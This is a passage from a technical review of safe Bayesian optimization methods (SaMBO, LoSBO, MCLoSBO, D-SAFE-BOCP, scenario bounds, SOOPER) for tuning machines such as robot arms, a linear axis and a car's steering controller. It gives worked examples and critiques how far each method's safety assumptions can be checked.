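Both readings are safe, but the second rules out the lengthscale of 2, which the first alone could not. The test is still weak with so little data. The longest lengthscale that passes is 1.41, nearly three times the true value, and SaMBO would select it because it gives the narrowest intervals.

The requirement c = 1 becomes very strict as the number of records grows. At the last split only one reading remains, and it must lie inside the 80% interval, within 1.28 standard deviations of the prediction. A GP with the correct parameters would fail this test one time in five. Twenty records, each replayed in both orders, give 40 such tests. If the tests are independent, the correct GP passes all of them about once in 7,500 attempts. SaMBO will therefore usually choose a GP with wider intervals than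 the correct one. This makes the search slower than necessary but provides a safety margin, which tends to grow with the number of records.

### Frontier search

Every candidate pair of lengthscale and variance needs a separate replay of all the records. Frontier search reduces the number of replays by using the direction in which c and s change. Shortening the lengthscale or raising the variance widens the intervals, so s rises, and c normally rises too or stays the same. One test can therefore rule out a whole region:

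1. Start with a rectangle of candidates whose widest corner passes and whose narrowest corner fails.
2. Test a candidate. If it passes, discard all candidates with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance, which would also pass but have wider intervals.
3. If it fails, discard all candidates with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance, which would also fail.
4. The remaining candidates lie between two staircase-shaped frontiers, one of passes and one of failures. Find the rectangle between them where a candidate can be furthest from the frontier of passes. Compare its centre and the midpoints of two of its sides, and test the point that reduces this distance most in the less favourable outcome.
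5. After a fixed number of tests, return the narrowest candidate that passed.

For the robot arm, if a prior with ℓ = 0.3 and κ² = 3 passes, there is no need to test ℓ = 0.2 with κ² = 4. If a prior with ℓ = 1 and κ² = 2 fails, there is no need to test ℓ = 2 with κ² = 1.

The gap between the frontiers also limits how much better the best candidate could be than the one found. Let D be the length of the starting rectangle's diagonal and L the fastest rate at which s changes across it. Rothfuss and colleagues prove that the sharpness found is within εLD of the optimum after at most

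$$3^{\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil} = O\big((1/\varepsilon)^{1.59}\big)$$

tests. (The paper prints the last factor of the error as 1/ε, but the proof gives ε.) The exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 3. It arises because halving the distance within one rectangle takes at most three tests and leaves at most three smaller rectangles. A grid search needs about (1/ε + 1)² tests for the same accuracy.

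| ε | Frontier search, at most | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9 | 25 |
| 1/8 | 27 | 81 |
| 1/16 | 81 | 289 |
| 1/32 | 243 | 1,089 |

SaMBO uses 20 tests, for which the theorem guarantees only ε = 1/4. The search did better in practice on a controller-tuning problem, where its solution was very close to the optimum after 20 tests. Those tests took about 95 seconds on 16 processor cores for 20 records of 400 readings each.

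Sharpness provably changes in the assumed direction, but it is only a rule of thumb that a longer lengthscale worsens calibration. The rule fails when the kernel variance is smaller than the variance of the data. Away from the readings, the GP then returns to a prior that is too narrow, and a longer lengthscale can improve coverage by delaying that return. An optimistic prior mean causes the same reversal. To avoid this reversal, Rothfuss and colleagues standardize the data and search only variances from 1 to 6, with lengthscales from 0.01 to 5. They scale h by half its largest absolute value in the earlier records and do not shift it, so the safety limit stays at 0.

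### From the checked GP to the learned prior

*Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021) introduced F-PACOH, which protects a safe search only if its hyper-prior is not overconfident. SaMBO therefore uses the GP from frontier search as the hyper-prior.

SaMBO learns separate priors for the objective and the safety function. Neural networks with three layers of 32 units compute the prior mean and the inputs to the kernel. Each of the 5,000 training steps applies the penalty at 20 settings, half from the records and half drawn at random from the whole range. The noise level stays at the value used in the replay, because a lower one would narrow the intervals that had passed the check. Training on 20 records of 400 readings took about four minutes. SaMBO-S then runs SafeOpt with the two learned priors, and SaMBO-G runs GoOSE.

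The replay tests the hyper-prior, not the learned prior that the search uses. In the earlier F-PACOH example with 25 arms, the hyper-prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the learned prior one of 0.34, so the search would run with a prior about a third as wide as the one that passed the replay. Rothfuss and colleagues argue convincingly that an overconfident hyper-prior will most likely make the whole method unsafe, but a calibrated hyper-prior can still lead to an overconfident learned prior where the records shift it away from the hyper-prior.

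The replay also starts after the first reading, so it never tests the intervals that apply before any trial. This matters for a learned mean, which can certify a setting as safe by itself, but not for the hyper-prior, whose mean of 0 cannot.

### Experiments on test functions and a linear axis

Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO on three problems. Two use standard test functions, Camelback and Eggholder, with random variations as the tasks. The third tunes three controller gains, one for position and two for velocity, on the Argus linear axis, a motion system from Schneeberger Linear Technology for inspecting silicon wafers. The search minimizes the position error while limiting vibration, measured from the frequency spectrum of the velocity error. Each Argus task uses a different step size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, because the axis responds differently at each scale.

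| Problem | Tuned parameters | Earlier tasks | Readings per task | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelback | 2 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Eggholder | 2 | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Linear axis | 3 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

The earlier readings came from SafeOpt runs with deliberately short lengthscales, and all were safe. This imitates a company that has tuned similar machines cautiously for years, but it also means the method needs a large archive. At 30 seconds per trial, 8,000 trials on the robot arm would take 67 hours, so the method makes sense only if the records already exist.

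The researchers ran the axis experiments in simulation and on the real machine. The simulator combined a copy of the real controller with a fitted model of the axis, including its five strongest resonances and a 2-millisecond delay. They tested every method on at least four unseen tasks, with five random seeds each.

SaMBO approached the optimum much faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE on all the problems, including the real axis, and no run violated the safety limit. SafeOpt and GoOSE also used kernel parameters from frontier search, so the comparison measures what the learned prior adds to a plain GP that already fits the earlier tasks. On Camelback, SaMBO-G's best guess after 100 trials was within about 0.02 of the optimal value, while GoOSE with a plain GP was more than 0.1 away.

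That advantage on Camelback held with as few as 10 earlier tasks, or with 50 readings per task. Doubling the number of tasks improved the result much more than doubling the readings, as expected from F-PACOH's penalty weight. This part of the study measured only how close the search came to the optimum, so it doesn't show whether the runs would stay safe with few tasks.

The safety function for Camelback contains an extra term that connects most of the safe regions, so the search could reach most of the safe area in small steps. This made the experiment a mild test of jumps to a separate region, where a learned prior has the least support from new readings.

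Rothfuss and colleagues tested the replay most directly on a grid of lengthscales and variances for the axis controller. At each grid point, they ran GoOSE for 200 trials and recorded the worst value of the safety function. No run with c = 1 had violations, and with the setting that frontier search chose, GoOSE was safe and learned quickly.

The same grid shows why c has to be exactly 1. Across all the settings, c varied only between about 0.998 and 1, yet some settings led to violations. Even when c is 0.999, there can easily be a dangerous error. Suppose the intervals fail at every level for the first ten splits of one record and pass everywhere else. With 20 records of 400 readings, c is still 0.9987, even though a safe search relies most on its prior in the early trials.

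### Misses that the average allows

Even with c = 1, the replay is weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee, which requires the confidence band to hold at every setting and after every trial. Each replay test averages over all the later readings in a record, so it can pass even if some readings lie outside their intervals. The highest level below 1 is 98.9%, or an interval of 2.56 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

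| Later readings | Allowed outside 1.28 standard deviations | Allowed outside 2.56 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 |
| 390 | 78 | 4 |

The level of 1 adds nothing because its interval is infinitely wide, so the test does not limit how far a reading can fall outside its interval. A record of 400 readings could pass even if the 11th to 14th were all far below their intervals, as long as the readings around them predict them well when the replay runs backwards. Those four settings might be the first steps towards the vibration limit. A new search with the same prior could take similar steps just as early, and a single reading below 0 would be a violation.

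Longer records make this problem worse. With fewer than 95 later readings, none may lie beyond 2.56 standard deviations, so the Camelback records, with 100 readings each, were a stricter test in this respect than the axis records.

One advantage of the replay over other calibration measures is that it penalizes only intervals that are too narrow. The calibration error in Iwata and Kumagai's *Meta-learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* also penalizes intervals that are too wide. In one of the paper's examples, the correction narrowed uncalibrated intervals that were too wide, which in a safety model would enlarge the safe set. The paper notes that its method could be combined with F-PACOH, but a safe version would need to keep only the corrections that widen the intervals.

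### Records with no unsafe readings

All the earlier readings were safe, so the replay never compares a prediction with a reading from beyond the limit. If a GP wrongly predicts safety there, the error does not affect c.

As with refitting the kernel, safe readings can still show that a lengthscale is too long if h falls gradually towards the limit. For example, the reading of h = 0.5 ruled out ℓ = 2.

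If the old searches never came near the limit, the replay can be badly misleading. Suppose all twenty arms returned noise-free readings of h = 1 at every gain tried, because their engineers found good settings early and stopped. With a kernel variance of 1, every lengthscale then passes the test, and the longest one allowed, 5, gives the narrowest intervals. For β = 2, a single reading of h = 1 on the new arm would certify gains up to 2.4 away, in a standardized range only 3.5 wide. The safe set would include any resonance in that interval. Noisy readings would lead to a more cautious choice, because the intervals must also cover the scatter, but the noise contains no information about the resonance.

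The company can reduce this risk by replaying recorded failures, or simulator runs at unsafe gains, in the same way as its other records. The simulator runs are a reliable test only if the simulated resonance is close to the real one.

### How many earlier tasks are enough

Rothfuss and colleagues warn that SaMBO may fail to ensure safety if there is too little data from earlier tasks or if those tasks differ systematically from the new one. They do not say how much data is enough, but a simple calculation gives an idea.

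Assume that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and call a task a failure if the prior is overconfident on it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
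| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 20 earlier tasks, the number for the linear axis, a record without failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 14%, or about one new machine in seven. With the 40 tasks for the test functions, this limit falls to 7%. The true rate may be far smaller, and an overconfident prior does not always lead to a violation, since the search may never visit the settings where the prior is wrong. But a company that wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs about 300 machines. Taking more readings from each machine does not help, because 400 readings from one arm describe only that arm.

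The first row applies to the engine test by Li and colleagues, which had a single earlier task, and the second to SaMBO's own experiments. Rothfuss and colleagues write that the absence of violations demonstrates that the chosen kernel parameters are safe. Twenty runs on four tasks are closer to four independent tests than to twenty, because the runs on one task share the same safety function. If a problem had only four test tasks, a result of no violations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The experiments support the method, but they are too small to demonstrate safety.

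The figures in the table are also too favourable for the replay itself, because SaMBO picks the narrowest GP that passes on all the earlier tasks, so its choice is guaranteed to have a clean record on them. The calculation is valid only for tasks that were not used to choose the prior.

For example, suppose that among the 20 old arms and the new one, the two most difficult determine how wide the intervals must be. Any of the 21 is equally likely to be the new arm, so the chance that the new arm is one of those two is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. In that case the replay never included it, and the chosen GP may be too narrow for it. With 40 old arms the chance is 4.9%.

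The company can measure this effect by leaving out each arm in turn, running frontier search and F-PACOH on the other 19 records, and replaying the omitted record with the resulting learned prior. Unlike the original check, this also tests the learned prior. At the speeds that Rothfuss and colleagues report, the 20 repetitions would take a little under two hours, a small effort compared with tuning a real machine. If the learned prior fails on even one of the omitted arms, the company should widen it or stop using it.

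Checking a prior against earlier tasks can't help if the new arm differs in kind from the old ones, as the heavily loaded arm did. Rothfuss and colleagues also point out that the records cover less of the range when more parameters are tuned. The learned prior then reverts to the plain GP over most settings, and the search slows down again. They know of no safe Bayesian optimization method that has succeeded on a high-dimensional problem with safety constraints.

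The researchers describe the framework as having no parameters for the user to set except the noise level, which can be estimated by repeating a measurement at the same setting. That is true for the new task, but someone had to choose the lengthscales that kept the SafeOpt runs safe on the earlier tasks, and in these experiments the researchers set them by hand. SaMBO relies on those cautious choices, so a company without a safe way to tune its first machines cannot start with it. The replay also ends when the new arm begins to move, whereas online conformal prediction can correct the safety check during the run.

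## Safety checks that rely less on the prior

A prior that fits all twenty old arms may still be wrong for the new one, and an engineer can't detect this from the old records. The engineer can limit the damage by using the prior to speed up the search and determining the safe set another way. Every such method still relies on an assumption about the machine, and the methods differ mainly in whether an engineer could detect a false assumption.

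### Source data as a guide only

SafeOpt's guarantee covers every setting in the safe set, however the algorithm picks among them, so the search can use two models. An informed model includes the source data, whether from a simulator, last year's arm or a learned prior, and is used to choose the next trial from the safe set. A cautious model uses only readings from the new arm, with a prior mean of 0 and a short lengthscale, and determines the safe set. If the source data are misleading, the search wastes a few trials on the wrong safe gains, but the safe set never grows beyond what the new arm's readings support.

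Inside the safe set, this keeps most of the benefit of transfer. Tighineanu and colleagues note that how much data an optimizer needs depends on how fast its model converges to the true function, and source data speed this up with or without a safety limit. Source data help less with expanding the safe set. Suppose the factory gain lies in the middle of a range ten lengthscales wide, and the old records put the best gain near the upper end. SafeOpt would extend the safe set in both directions, while the guided search would extend it only upwards and save about half of the outward steps. Each remaining step would be as short as before, because the cautious model needs a nearby reading from the new arm. The search also cannot reach a separate safe region above a resonance, so it loses the largest advantage that source data can offer.

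None of the safe transfer methods described so far separates using prior information to guide the search from using it to judge safety. The source data in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, SaMSBO and CoSBO all influence the safe set, and so does the learned prior in SaMBO. GoOSE would allow this separation, because its optimizer could use source data without any change to its safety model.

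The arrangement is only as safe as the cautious model. If that model's lengthscale is too long, it certifies unsafe gains, and the source data could then draw the search towards one of them. An engineer can instead use the source data to rule out gains, so that the new arm tries a gain only if the cautious model certifies it and the old arm did not shake there. Wrong source data can then remove safe gains but never add unsafe ones. However, if the old arm shook at a gain that is safe on the new arm, excluding that gain could block the path to the best one.

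### Certifying settings with a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues took the GP out of the safety check altogether. Their method, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a limit L on how steeply h can change and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. A reading y at gain x′ then certifies every gain x for which

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$$

The noise raised the reading by at most E, and h can fall by at most L|x − x′| between x′ and x, so h(x) can't be below 0. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

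In LoSBO, the GP only chooses the next trial. The user can add source data to it, refit its kernel or change β during the run without affecting safety, so LoSBO is well suited to an informed prior. Fiedler and colleagues did not test that combination, since their GPs started from a mean of 0.

For the robot arm, let L be 2 per unit of gain and E be 0.1. The table shows a search that moves up from the factory gain, always trying the highest certified gain next.

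| Gain above the factory setting | Reading of h | Distance certified | Highest certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The steps shrink as the readings approach the limit. Entering L = 4 would halve the distance that each reading certifies. Entering too small an L is dangerous, because if the true slope can reach 4 and the user enters 2, the first reading admits a gain where h could be as low as −0.9.

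A slope limit is a weaker assumption than a norm bound. Under a squared exponential kernel, a function with norm at most B can't change faster than Bκ/ℓ, so B = 2, κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.5 imply a slope limit of L = 4. A slope limit doesn't imply a norm bound, because many functions with a modest slope have a very large norm or lie outside the kernel's function space.

LoSBO had no violations on the 100 random functions that Fiedler and colleagues used for Real-β-SafeOpt. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start, compared with 30.4% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm bound, and it covered 90.9% of the distance from the safety limit to the maximum, compared with 82.5%. Both algorithms had the same slope limit, so the difference comes from the GP's intervals. LoSBO could choose its trials with β = 2, a value too small for a valid confidence band but one that speeds up the search.

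These results somewhat overstate how well LoSBO would work in practice. The researchers calculated L from the true function, which a real user would not know, and added 10%. The noise in most of their experiments was at most 0.01. With more noise LoSBO would perform worse, because each certificate depends on a single reading, whereas a GP averages over several. There is also no proof that LoSBO eventually finds the best setting it could safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore in some unusual cases, although they saw none.

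The safe set in LoSBO is a union of balls around the tested settings. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant for problems with more parameters, runs a standard optimizer inside each ball and picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. This avoids the grid of candidate settings that makes SafeOpt impractical beyond about three parameters.

### The slope limit on a car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety functions. Their version, MCLoSBO, gives each function its own L and E and admits a setting only if every function has a reading that certifies it. (The printed formula applies the latest reading at every setting in the safe set, but the proof uses it only at the setting that produced it.)

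They tuned up to three parameters of a car's steering controller. One safety function kept the car within 2 metres of its planned path. The other limited the turning rate to 0.2 radians per second after an artificial 1-metre error on a straight, because a controller that follows curves closely may start to oscillate on straights. This second limit slows the search. In simulation, it had L = 3 and E = 0.1, with each parameter scaled to a range of width 1. Even a noise-free reading with the largest possible margin, 0.2, then certifies only settings within 0.033 of the one tested.

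Menn and colleagues compared MCLoSBO with SafeOpt-MC in simulation, with 100 runs each for one, two and three parameters. Neither algorithm had a safety violation, so the comparison shows no safety advantage for the slope rule. The two performed similarly when MCLoSBO waited for each result before choosing the next setting. A version of MCLoSBO that chose the next setting while the car was still driving the current lap did better with two and three parameters. This improvement is unlikely to come from the slope rule, because both versions used it. Refitting the kernel during the run does not compromise safety here, but it made the final result more variable and sometimes worse.

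On a real Opel Astra, they first tuned one parameter in 15 trials and improved the objective by 70%. They then started from a safe setting found in that run, tuned all three parameters in 13 trials and gained another 28%. No trial broke a limit. They set the slope limits from expert knowledge and the simulations, so a simulator still influenced the safety check, but through a single number for each limit.

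A communication fault fed false readings to the optimizer during these tests. Menn and colleagues take the good outcome as a sign of robustness, but the car was probably also lucky, because a false reading can be wrong by more than E, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Correcting β from feedback

Zhang and colleagues use the outcome of each trial to correct β. Their algorithm, D-SAFE-BOCP, does this with online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's intervals according to its recent errors. It assumes nothing about h, so the kernel can be arbitrarily wrong. It does need a safe seed, noise-free feedback on whether each trial was safe, and a limit α on the share of unsafe trials.

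The algorithm keeps a score a, which rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha'), \qquad \beta_t = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + \mathrm{clip}(a_t)}{2}\right)$$

Here e_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is the size of the correction, F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the clip function limits the score to values from 0 to 1. A score of 1 or more makes β infinite, which leaves only the seed in the safe set. For a run of T trials, the constant α′ is

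$$\alpha' = \frac{T\alpha - 1 - (1-a_1)/\eta}{T-1}$$

Suppose the robot arm has 20 trials, α = 0.1 and η = 2, and the score starts at 0.95.

| Trials so far | Score | β for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| 3 safe | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 6 safe | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 10 safe | −0.08 | 0 |
| 10 safe, then 1 unsafe | 1.82 | Infinite |

Safe trials make the algorithm less cautious. After ten of them, β is 0, and the safe set contains every gain where the predicted h is at least 0. With a prior mean of 0 and only positive readings, the set usually includes gains far from any trial. After the violation, the algorithm repeats the seed for the remaining nine trials.

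Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of unsafe trials over the whole run stays within α. The guarantee doesn't apply to individual trials. They state the result for any α above 0, but the proof needs α′ to be positive, which requires αT to exceed 1. A run of 20 trials therefore needs a target above 5%. The algorithm can't guarantee a run without violations, so it is unsuitable for an arm that would break at the first violation.

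In the experiment where SafeOpt used a lengthscale three times too long, D-SAFE-BOCP with α = 0.3 kept its share of unsafe trials below 30% throughout the 50 trials, while SafeOpt did not. D-SAFE-BOCP also found better settings than SafeOpt after trial 13. By trial 20 it had reached 97.5% of the best possible objective value, three percentage points more than SafeOpt had reached by trial 25.

In runs of 20 trials with α = 0.1, D-SAFE-BOCP met its safety target with either lengthscale, reaching 84.5% of the optimum with the correct one and about 87.5% with the wrong one. SafeOpt reached about 83% without any violations when given the correct kernel and a sufficient norm bound. In this test, tolerating unsafe trials therefore improved the result very little when the prior was correct.

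The probabilistic counterpart, P-SAFE-BOCP, handles noisy readings. It counts a trial as unsafe if the reading is below a threshold ω greater than 0, so that noise rarely hides a real violation. With 25 trials, normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a reliability of 90%, ω is about 0.26. The share of unsafe trials then stays within α with probability at least 90%. This guarantee assumes only an upper bound on how often large noise values occur, which the user can estimate from noise samples. In the test with the wrong lengthscale, P-SAFE-BOCP met the safety requirement at every noise level. However, if the seed's own margin is well below ω, most readings there count as violations and the search never leaves the seed.

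Conformal prediction can also bring earlier data into the safety check. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) studies medical trials in which a new treatment is safe if it is not much worse than the standard one. Since nobody can observe how a patient on the new drug would have done on the standard drug, the method predicts that outcome from earlier patients. It adds a margin, taken from the prediction errors on a separate group, so that the true outcome on the standard drug lies below the resulting bound with probability 1 − ε. The new treatment passes if its measured outcome is no more than a tolerance below this bound. The algorithm adjusts β as before, with a stricter target to allow for the probability ε that the bound fails.

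Using earlier data this way does not require a correct model, but the earlier patients must be comparable to the new ones. If the trial moves to a hospital with older patients, Avery and colleagues give more weight to older patients in the earlier records. The same correction would work for robot arms carrying heavier payloads only if the earlier records included some heavily loaded arms.

### Samples in place of formulas

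The scenario approach, a technique from control engineering, computes a bound from random samples instead of deriving it mathematically. One draws many cases from a distribution and chooses a bound that covers them all. A theorem then limits the probability that the next case from the same distribution falls outside the bound.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* obtains its noise bound in this way. The user must be able to draw samples from the noise distribution. Before each trial, the algorithm draws noise values and keeps the largest. With one safety function, 71 samples suffice at the first trial and 128 at the twentieth for a bound that the real noise exceeds with a probability of at most 10%. The confidence that this holds for all trials is 99.9%. The multiplier becomes

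$$\beta = B + \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{s}\,\lVert \bar{\boldsymbol\varepsilon} \rVert$$

where the vector **ε̄** lists the noise bounds of all trials so far and λ is a number below 1 that depends on the kernel matrix. The norm bound B is still there, so an error in the kernel or in B is as dangerous as in SafeOpt.

In a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new method stayed safe while the standard confidence intervals led to violations. But the standard method was given a noise level of 0.00001, far below the actual one, so its violations are more likely due to the wrong noise level than to the heavy tails. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation, with B simply set to 1.

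*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) removes the norm bound by sampling whole functions. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their weights. In every round, the algorithm draws many functions and changes the weights of each as little as possible to make it agree with the readings up to noise. The lower bound at each setting is the lowest value among these functions. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theorem required 21,338 functions. A refinement that counts how many functions touch the bounds needed 674, after drawing 1,877 in total.

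The proof replaces the norm bound with the assumption that, in every round, the true h is a draw from the same distribution as the adjusted functions, which amounts to a complete prior. This prior can include sudden jumps, which are hard to represent with a GP, but if the user's distribution contains no sharp resonances, none of the 674 functions will show one. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work. A company could base the assumption on evidence by using the vibration curves of real arms as its samples, but it would need hundreds of arms.

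The guarantee applies to each trial separately, and at the 10% level used in the experiments, each trial is safe with at least 90% probability. If each of 20 trials independently had a 10% chance of failure, only 12% of runs would have no violation. The real failure rate is presumably much lower, because the lowest of several hundred functions is a cautious bound. An experiment on a real pendulum, kept upright by a rotating arm, had no violation in 20 trials.

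### A safe policy as a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses prior knowledge to provide a fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, is for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions. It starts with a conservative policy from a simulator or offline data, which must be safe for every model within a stated distance of the simulator. A new policy may act as long as the safety cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, stays within a budget. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over mid-trial. For the robot arm, this would mean monitoring the vibration and returning to the factory gain before the damage adds up. In SafeOpt, an optimistic simulator can cause a bad gain to be certified as safe, and the arm then runs the whole trial at that gain. In SOOPER, the simulator leads to harm only if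 the conservative policy is itself unsafe, or if the learned model underestimates the remaining cost and the switch comes too late. A conservative policy that is too cautious lowers performance at first, until the algorithm learns a better one. The safety proof still assumes known slope limits and a known norm bound for the system's dynamics, and it limits only the expected safety cost, so a single run can still go badly. The approach also fails if the machine breaks before the conservative policy can take over.

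### Which assumptions a user can check

| Method | What safety depends on | Can the user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source data as a guide, target-only GP | Kernel and norm bound for the new machine | Only in part, by replaying earlier tasks |
| LoSBO and MCLoSBO | Slope limit and noise limit | Largely, from physics, simulations and old records |
| D-SAFE-BOCP | Exact feedback on safety, and a machine that survives violations | Yes |
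| P-SAFE-BOCP | How often large noise values occur, and a machine that survives violations | Yes, from repeated measurements |
| Scenario bound on the noise | Norm bound, kernel and noise distribution | The noise yes, the norm bound no |
| Function-based bound | Distribution of functions that includes the true one | Only with records from many machines |
| SOOPER | Safe fallback policy, norm bound and slope limits for the dynamics | The fallback partly, the norm bound no |

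The conformal methods have the easiest assumptions to check but give the weakest guarantees. When each violation is serious, a slope limit is the best candidate, because an engineer can express it in physical units and compare it with data. Safe readings are also better evidence for a slope limit than for a lengthscale, because the limit only has to hold where h is at least 0. For example, if h starts at 0.9 and falls by at most 2 per unit of gain while it is positive, it stays positive for any change in gain smaller than 0.45, however steeply it drops after reaching 0.

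Records from twenty old arms give twenty values for the steepest slope on the safe side. If the new arm is comparable to them, the chance that it is steeper than all twenty is 1 in 21, or about 5%, and a safety factor on L reduces the risk further. The old trials must use closely spaced gains, because the average slope between two distant gains can hide a steep stretch between them. As with the replay test, the trials must also have come close to the limit, where a resonance would make the curve steepest.
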